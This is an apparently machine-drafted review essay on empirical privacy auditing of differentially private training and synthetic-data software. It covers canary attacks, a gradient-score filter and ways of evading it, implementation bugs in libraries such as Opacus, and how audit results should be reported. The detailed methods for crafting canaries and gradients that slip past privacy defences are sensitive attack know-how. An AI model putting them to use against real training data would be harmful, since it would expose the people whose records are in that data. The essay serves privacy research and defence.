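This test needs a sensitive attack. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) introduces synthetic canaries that detected more memorisation than earlier ones in a model trained with DP-SGD. But the noise multiplier was about 0.004, far too low for a meaningful privacy guarantee. To be useful for this test, the canaries would also have to outperform earlier ones at the noise levels Hu and colleagues used.

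### A filter that lowers the estimates

Modi and colleagues kept the proven bound fixed in a different way. Their filter scores each record, by default using the largest coordinate of its gradient, and drops the highest-scoring records after every pass over the data. Dropping five records per class after each pass removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data and 8.3% of the MNIST training data over 100 passes.

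The filter preserves the privacy guarantee, even though the records it drops depend on the data, because adding one record to the dataset changes the set of remaining records by only one. Suppose four records score 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the filter drops the top two, leaving those that score 4 and 2. If we add a canary that scores 10, the filter drops the canary and the record scoring 9, leaving those that score 7, 4 and 2. The two remaining datasets differ only by the record scoring 7, so the usual bound for the next training step still applies.

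This works only if the other records have the same scores in both cases. Modi and colleagues therefore let a score depend only on the record itself and the current noisy model. The training method must also treat records the same regardless of their order.

For the ClipBKD canary at a proven bound of 10, the filter cut the estimate from 2.93 to 0 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.46 to 0 on MNIST. Test accuracy fell from 71.0% to 70.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.6% to 97.9% on MNIST. In one of the 25 main comparisons, on the Purchase data, accuracy fell by more than four points.

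These estimates follow the usual convention. With a held-out threshold and the direct conversion instead, the ClipBKD estimates without the filter were 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on MNIST, so there was little or nothing for the filter to reduce. The best statistically valid evidence comes from the larger MNIST audit, which used a blank canary and 1,000 models. There, the estimate fell from 0.89 without the filter to 0 with it.

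The results for blank canaries on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. Filtering after every pass gave estimates of 0.36 and 0.43 in two experiments, while in another experiment an audit without the filter gave 0.46. Filtering only every tenth pass gave 1.39.

### Less leakage or weaker attacks?

As Modi and colleagues acknowledge, the filter may have reduced the true privacy parameter or only disabled current attacks.

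The filter probably does reduce privacy loss for the canaries themselves. In one experiment, it dropped a mislabelled image after about six of the 100 passes. In the linear-loss approximation, the image then has 6% of its usual effect on the final model, while the total noise stays the same. A mu of 2 would fall to 0.12, and epsilon would fall from 10 to about 0.4.

The true privacy parameter is a maximum over all possible records, including those the filter keeps. A canary that the filter drops early reveals little about that maximum. The best canary against filtered training might be one with a strong influence and an unremarkable score.

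Modi and colleagues tried to build a canary that would stay under the filter's threshold. They repeatedly adjusted an MNIST image, simulating training at each step and penalising the image if its gradient exceeded the threshold. The best version survived an average of 16.7 passes, up from about 6, but it was harder to detect. Its estimate was 1.96 without the filter, compared with 2.45 for the original image, and 0 with the filter, compared with 0.65.

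The attempt may have failed because of its method. Optimising an image's effect on the final model would have taken too much compute, so they looked for an image that the untrained model already assigned to the wrong label. The model has less to memorise from such an image. The failure is some evidence that the filter is hard to evade with images, but an attempt with a better objective might succeed.

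#### Attacks that set the gradients

Attackers who could set gradients directly did much better. In one test, Modi and colleagues inserted 500 copies of a canary whose gradient stayed just below the filter's threshold. The estimate was 27.26 with and without the filter, close to the highest value possible with 400 models. This estimate measures how well the attacker detects all 500 records together, so it can exceed the bound of 10, which applies to a single record.

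In another test, the filter increased leakage. The attacker inserted 500 canaries with gradients of size 1 and 600 with gradients of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter dropped the larger gradients, so nothing cancelled the smaller ones, and the estimate rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This attack needs 1,100 records and knowledge of the filter's settings. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce it with crafted inputs because they couldn't control the size of the gradients throughout training.

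A single canary could probably evade the default filter too. Clipping limits a gradient's total length, but the filter scores a gradient only by its largest coordinate. A gradient spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates can have the full permitted length while no coordinate exceeds a hundredth of it. If enough other records score higher and don't interfere, the filter doesn't affect this canary, and an attacker who sees every step can measure its full effect. The true privacy parameter for the strongest attacker covered by the proof should therefore be about as high as it was without the filter. Any real improvement in privacy would have to be against weaker attackers, such as those who can insert only ordinary inputs and see only the final model.

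#### The records left behind

Removing exposed records can expose others. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, removed the 5,000 most vulnerable records from a training set. The average attack advantage then rose from 0.42 to 0.80 on the ten worst cases, which were the remaining records without duplicates whose vulnerability had increased most. Random records showed no such general increase, but the advantage on some records that had initially looked safe rose to as much as 0.22.

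Modi and colleagues looked for this effect by training 500 filtered MNIST models with a blank canary and 500 without, and measuring the loss on every other record. The strongest signal was much weaker than the canary's had been without the filter, and it fell to zero with a held-out threshold. But all of those other records were in the training data of all 1,000 models. As described, the test can therefore show whether another record's loss reveals the canary's presence, but not how exposed that record is itself. The first question matters because the canary changes which records the filter drops. To answer the second, an auditor would have to train filtered models with and without each record of interest, starting with those that score just below the filter's threshold.

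The filter also affects some groups much more than others. On coloured MNIST digits with a 95% majority colour in each class, it removed 28% and 21% of the two minority groups and less than 1% of each majority group. When the minority was 0.5% of each class, the filter removed the entire minority. Dropping these records may protect the people they describe, but the model also learns less about them.

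### Estimates as a target

Modi and colleagues propose that developers try to lower audit estimates alongside the proven bound. They expect auditors to respond to new defences with stronger attacks, which would change the estimates developers are trying to lower. This exchange could be productive, since Modi and colleagues' filter has already given auditors a specific problem to work on.

Developers may select methods for their resistance to known attacks, which would bias their estimates of leakage. Part of this bias is statistical. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a filter that all leak equally, with 200 models on each side, and each estimate of mu has a standard error of 0.13. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.2 too low on average. Testing the chosen version on new models removes this part of the bias, and Modi and colleagues used separate models to choose their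 training settings.

New models don't help if every version has been tested against the same attacks. A developer could settle on a filter that removes mislabelled and blank images but misses an equally revealing kind of record that no audit has tried. HAMP, which disguised a model's confidence, failed in this way against the label-only attack. The filter did better against the same attack, which detected 0.95% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 28.5% for HAMP. That 0.95% still corresponds to a raw epsilon of about 2.3, in models trained without differential privacy.

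The best safeguard is to hold out attacks, as well as models, from development. The developer would fix the method and its settings, and a separate team would then design attacks with full knowledge of both. A low leakage estimate from that team would be much stronger evidence of privacy than one from the audits that guided the design.

Developers can also optimise against a proven bound. The bound remains valid however hard they do so, provided the proof accounts for any use of private data in tuning. But the experiments of Hu and colleagues suggest that developers who seek the best accuracy at a fixed epsilon will tend to choose settings that increase memorisation, which the bound doesn't measure.

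## How audit results should be reported and relied on

People draw four kinds of conclusion from audits. The table lists them from the best supported to the worst.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The procedure breaks its guarantee | A valid lower bound above the proven bound, for the same definition of neighbours |
| It leaks at least this much | A valid lower bound, quoted with its threat model |
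| One setting leaks more than another | Steady attack efficiency, and a difference larger than the sampling error |
| It leaks at most this much | A proof, since no attack can show it |

### Broken guarantees

Comparing an audit's lower bound with the proven bound is conclusive only when the lower bound is higher. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, found several such cases in software that generates synthetic data (artificial records that imitate a sensitive dataset). They audited six implementations of three algorithms. Each experiment used 10,000 models: up to 6,000 to build the attack, 2,000 to choose the threshold and 2,000 to calculate the lower bound.

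An old version of the DataSynthesizer library added too little noise, so its true epsilon was about twice the claimed one. At claimed epsilons of 1 and 2, the audit measured 2.03 and 3.92, very close to the true values. At a claimed epsilon of 4, it detected the violation but underestimated it, and at 10 it detected no violation. The true values there would be about 8 and 20, but even a perfect attack on 1,000 models per side can certify an epsilon of only about 5.6. Tests for this kind of bug should therefore use a small claimed epsilon.

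Four of the six implementations also read the list of possible values in each column directly from the private data. If only one person has a rare value, its appearance in the synthetic data reveals that their record was in the private data. An attack using only the synthetic data distinguished whether such a record had been included with an AUC of at least 0.95.

The largest discrepancy was in software that experts had already checked for a NIST competition. With a batch size of 1 and a claimed epsilon of 0.1, the estimate was 35.8. At small epsilons, the software used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so adding a record changed the number of steps. The figure of 35.8 relies on the Gaussian conversion and is close to the maximum that conversion can give with 1,000 models per side. An attack with so few errors would still give an estimate above 5 with the direct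 conversion, so the Gaussian assumption affects only the reported size of the violation.

Attacks with more access missed this bug because they targeted the discriminator, the network that learns to tell real records from artificial ones, while the bug mainly affected the generator.

#### Finding bugs without an attack

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked the software's internal steps instead of attacking its output. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records what each noise-adding step returns. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, and makes each noise-adding step return its recorded value. Everything outside those steps should be identical in both runs. If something differs, private data has reached code that was supposed to be independent of it. The tool also checks that the inputs to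 each noise-adding step differ by no more than the noise was designed to hide.

An audit of 12 open-source libraries reported 13 violations. In MOSTLY AI's synthetic-data engine, two steps could each use the full epsilon on the same column while the software counted it only once, so the true epsilon was double the reported one. In Synthcity, one configuration set the noise to zero. The audit also found a mistake in SmartNoise SQL that made the reported epsilon too high, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily but doesn't break the privacy guarantee.

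This method takes two runs, while a statistical audit takes thousands. It identifies the noise-adding step where a violation occurs, but a developer still has to trace the cause in the code. Cebere and colleagues say that a flagged bug is a real programming error, but that a clean result proves nothing about untested datasets and code paths. Flagging a bug also doesn't show how much an attacker could learn from it. One such bug is in Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, which calculates the expected batch size from the number of private records.

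#### The divisor in DP-SGD

The last operation in a DP-SGD step divides the noisy sum of gradients by the expected batch size. The usual proof leaves out this division, which is valid if the divisor is a public constant. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) analysed the case where the software calculates the divisor from the number of records, $N$. Adding a record then increases the divisor, which multiplies the noise in the update by $N/(N+1)$.

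Nobody could notice this in one coordinate, but a model with $n$ parameters provides $n$ measurements of the same noise level. For large $N$, an attacker who can subtract the gradients gets, from the noise level alone, a mu per step of roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{N}.$$

With 60,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, mu is about 0.03 per step. Over 10,000 steps, it would add up to about 2.9 for an attacker who sees every update.

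The experimental evidence is much narrower than the theory. Wang and colleagues audited a single training step on 4 records versus 5 for four published methods, and leakage exceeded the claimed guarantee in every case. They rebuilt three of the methods on a version of Opacus that matched the published descriptions. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus in which leakage on a small dataset was about 2.5, although the software reported 1.2. In that audit, the reported figure was accurate for large datasets. Wang and colleagues' own attack takes too much computation to run on large datasets, so no audit has confirmed their theoretical result that leakage exceeds the claimed guarantee there too.

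A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance. The problem also disappears if neighbouring datasets differ by one replaced record, because they then have the same size. The same code can therefore violate a guarantee under one definition of neighbours and satisfy it under another, so an auditor who reports a violation has to say which definition the software's stated guarantee uses.

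#### False alarms

A lower bound with 95% confidence can be too high up to 5% of the time. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro ran their main attack in 24 experiments on ordinary data, so they could have expected up to about one false alarm even if all the software had been correct. Their results are convincing because the margins were large and they then found plausible causes in the code. They were also right not to count an estimate of 2.01 at a claimed epsilon of 2, since it varied by 0.35 between repetitions. An auditor who finds a narrow violation should repeat that experiment on new models before announcing it.

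### Leakage of at least a stated amount

A lower bound above zero shows that some leakage exists, even if it is below the proven bound. How much that leakage matters depends on who could exploit it. For an algorithm called MST with a proven epsilon of 4, Annamalai and colleagues estimated epsilon at 3.10 when the attacker could inspect the fitted model and 0.00 when the attacker had only the synthetic data. The 3.10 applies to anyone who can at least inspect the fitted model. It does not measure the risk from an organisation's customers who receive only the synthetic data.

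An audit result also depends on the training data. The auditors got 3.10 using neighbouring datasets with only two other records in common, and one of the datasets contained an extra copy of the target record. This is a fair test of the guarantee, which covers such datasets, but a poor estimate of the risk to one person among 30,000. Readers can use the claim "at least 3.10 for an attacker who sees the fitted model, on a tiny dataset built for the test", but not "MST leaks 3.10", which omits these conditions.

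### More leakage in one setting than in another

Comparing estimates also requires an attack that works about equally well in every setting, which auditors can rarely verify. The same audit ran into this problem when it tested two implementations of the PrivBayes algorithm at a claimed epsilon of 4, using only their synthetic data. On one small dataset, it estimated epsilon at 4.35 for DataSynthesizer's implementation and 1.38 for one from the company Hazy. When the dataset already contained a copy of the target record, the estimates were 4.36 and 2.64.

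DataSynthesizer's version appears to leak three times as much on the first dataset but less than twice as much on the second, even though the software was the same. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from these figures that it leaks more, but not how many times more.

### Leakage of at most a stated amount

Many companies treat a large distance between a real record and the nearest synthetic one as a sign that synthetic data is safe. Annamalai and colleagues turned this distance measure into an attack and compared it with one that trains a classifier on the answers to queries about the target record. The classifier detected violations in 16 of the 24 experiments, and the distance measure detected 7. In the nine experiments that only the classifier caught, its AUC was at least 0.95, while the distance measure's was close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. In those cases, a company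 that relied on the distance measure would have approved software that exposed its most unusual records almost completely.

Running more attacks reduces the risk of underestimating leakage but does not remove it. If several teams independently design strong attacks and all of them fail, that is some evidence of low leakage. However, it does not establish an upper limit on leakage at any confidence level, because a confidence level accounts for chance in the trials, not for untried attacks.

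### Should estimates serve as a measure of privacy?

In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines set out to build a good privacy measure for synthetic data and found arguments both for and against auditing. They wanted a score that reflects the success of a clearly defined attack, is hard to game, covers vulnerable groups as well as average people, and can be compared with a proven limit. Auditing meets most of these requirements. An auditor can pick canaries from the whole population, a minority or the outliers, and can convert the attack's success into a lower bound on epsilon.

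Haney and colleagues argue against relying on the audit result because too many details affect it. The canaries, the attacker's knowledge of the population, the attack and its tuning all made a large difference, and no attack was best against every generator. They successfully attacked every combination of dataset and generator they tried, often where standard open-source metrics would have rated the generator safe. A low score might mean that the generator is safe or that the measurement is bad, and a user can't tell which from the score.

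Privacy proofs can also be of little use. A proven epsilon of 10 still allows an attacker to go from a slight suspicion to near certainty. If two methods both have that bound, the proof gives no reason to prefer either, and an imperfect measurement may be the only information available for choosing between them.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* takes a position between these. It calls for an audit before anyone uses or shares synthetic data, to complement the theoretical guarantee and give a clearer picture of practical risk. This is plainly right for finding bugs. An audit is less useful for judging risk, because a low estimate gives only weak reassurance, although a high one is still a warning. The rule of thumb that an audit can make up for a proven epsilon above 10 is therefore hard to defend. For example, MST's estimate of 0.00 would have looked like excellent evidence of privacy until someone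 inspected the model.

#### The argument that audits exaggerate

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, worry about the opposite mistake. They think membership inference makes ordinary models look more dangerous than they are, so developers give up accuracy for protection that nobody needs. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set five conditions for a realistic threat. One concerns the training data, which must be such that membership can reveal something sensitive. The other four concern the attack and the model it targets:

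- The model's accuracy is at most 10 percentage points higher on its training data than on new data.
- Its accuracy is within 5% of the best known result.
- The attack's "member" answers are right at least 95% of the time when only a tenth of the candidates are members.
- The attack is affordable.

No combination met all four requirements. The 95% requirement is harder to meet when fewer of the candidates are members. One attack detected 7.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its "member" answers are right 98.7% of the time if half of the candidates are members, but 89% of the time if a tenth are.

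Jebreel and colleagues also describe a paradox. An attacker can be certain of learning someone's private attribute from membership only if the training data cover the whole population, in which case membership isn't secret. If the data cover only part of the population, they might contain a similar person instead.

The paradox doesn't help when membership is itself the secret, as in a dataset of HIV patients, which they acknowledge. Their own results on Texas hospital records are also worrying, because the attack by Carlini and colleagues detected 33.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If a tenth of the candidates were in the data, about 97% of the records it labeled as members would be members. They count such attacks as reliable but object to the computation required, since this one trains between 32 and 256 extra models. That objection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and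 a model published now can't be recalled when that happens.

The finding that no combination met all four conditions is also weaker evidence against the attacks than it seems. For 24 of the 61 combinations, the original papers didn't report enough to judge whether the model was overfitted. Many of the others used weak or overfitted models, which shows that researchers seldom attacked good models but doesn't show that the attacks fail on them.

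Their criticism applies to anyone who presents a worst-case audit as the risk to an average person. It has little bearing on audits that test a guarantee, because the guarantee covers the worst case. It also fits the findings of Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines better than it first appears to, because a strong attack can overstate what a typical snoop would manage even when a weak metric understates what a determined expert could do to the same data.

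#### Lowering the estimate on purpose

Modi and colleagues go furthest, proposing that developers lower the audit estimate alongside the proven bound. A change like their filter leaves the proven bound unchanged, so the formal guarantee holds even if the lower estimate is misleading. This is the best defence against the objection that their proposal only produces resistance to known attacks.

Membership-inference estimates are a reasonable way to choose between methods with the same proven bound and similar accuracy. It would be a mistake to accept a higher proven bound in exchange for a lower estimate, because that would loosen a limit on every attack for the sake of a result about a few of them.

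### What a report should contain

*Canaries in the Bank*, the September 2026 audit of Private Evolution, is a useful example because its auditors fixed their attacks in advance and reported nearly everything a reader needs. Private Evolution produces synthetic text without training a model on private data. A server sends users a bank of 8,192 candidate texts, and each user's device votes for the ones closest to that user's records. The server receives only the vote totals with Gaussian noise added, keeps the most popular candidates and generates more like them.

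The auditors asked whether a server that follows these rules could detect one person through its choice of candidates. They replaced 64 of the candidates with probes meant to attract the canary's votes. The probes were copies or paraphrases of a real user's texts or, for an artificial user whose records were random strings, other random strings.

| What to state | The Private Evolution audit |
|---|---|
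| Threat model | The server chooses the candidates and knows the canary's records, but sees only noisy totals |
| Neighbouring datasets | One user, with up to 64 records, added or removed |
| Canaries | Five for each of eight attacks |
| Number of trials | One million with the canary eligible to take part, one million without |
| Confidence level | 95% for each attack, shared among its five canaries |
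| Choice of threshold | Fixed on separate users before the final test |
| Gaussian assumption | Used to design the attack's score, but not to calculate epsilon |
| Proven bound | 1.695 at a delta of $10^{-5}$ |
| Estimates | From about 0.25 to 1.12, depending on the attack, dataset and bank |

Each row can change how a reader should interpret the estimate. Earlier audits showed that the threshold and the Gaussian assumption alone can change it several-fold. The auditors made no correction across the eight attacks, so the 95% in the confidence row applies to an attack that a reader picks before looking at the results, not to the highest figure among the eight.

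The threat model should also cover how the server made its candidates. In the paper's main comparison, a language model generated them from category labels alone, and the best attack with natural text reached 0.56 on Yelp reviews and 0.68 on tweets, or at most 40% of the proven bound. When the model was also given three public examples, the best natural-text attack on tweets reached 0.93, or 55% of the bound.

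Auditors should also publish the raw counts of detections and false alarms. The paper gives two estimates for the attack that used no probes, on tweets and with the label-only bank: 0.252 in one table and 0.475 in another. With the counts, a reader could work out which is right.

Even a million trials are few for this audit. The protocol limits a user's effect to one standard deviation of the noise, and the canary takes part in only a tenth of the trials in which it is eligible. A perfect attack then reaches an epsilon of 1.695 only at a threshold with about 8 false alarms per million trials, and the correction for chance makes such a small count nearly useless. The best threshold for a million trials gives roughly 130 false alarms. At that threshold, a perfect attack would certify an epsilon of about 1.0 on average, and the best of five canaries would reach about 1.1.

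The random-string attacks reached an estimate of 1.1, so they were probably close to perfect, and most of the gap between that estimate and the proven bound of 1.695 comes from the limited number of trials. The estimate of 0.93 for natural text is also much closer to 1.1 than to 1.695. Before they start, auditors can calculate the highest estimate that a perfect attack could achieve with the planned number of trials. Reporting that figure would keep readers from mistaking a low estimate caused by too few trials for evidence of privacy.
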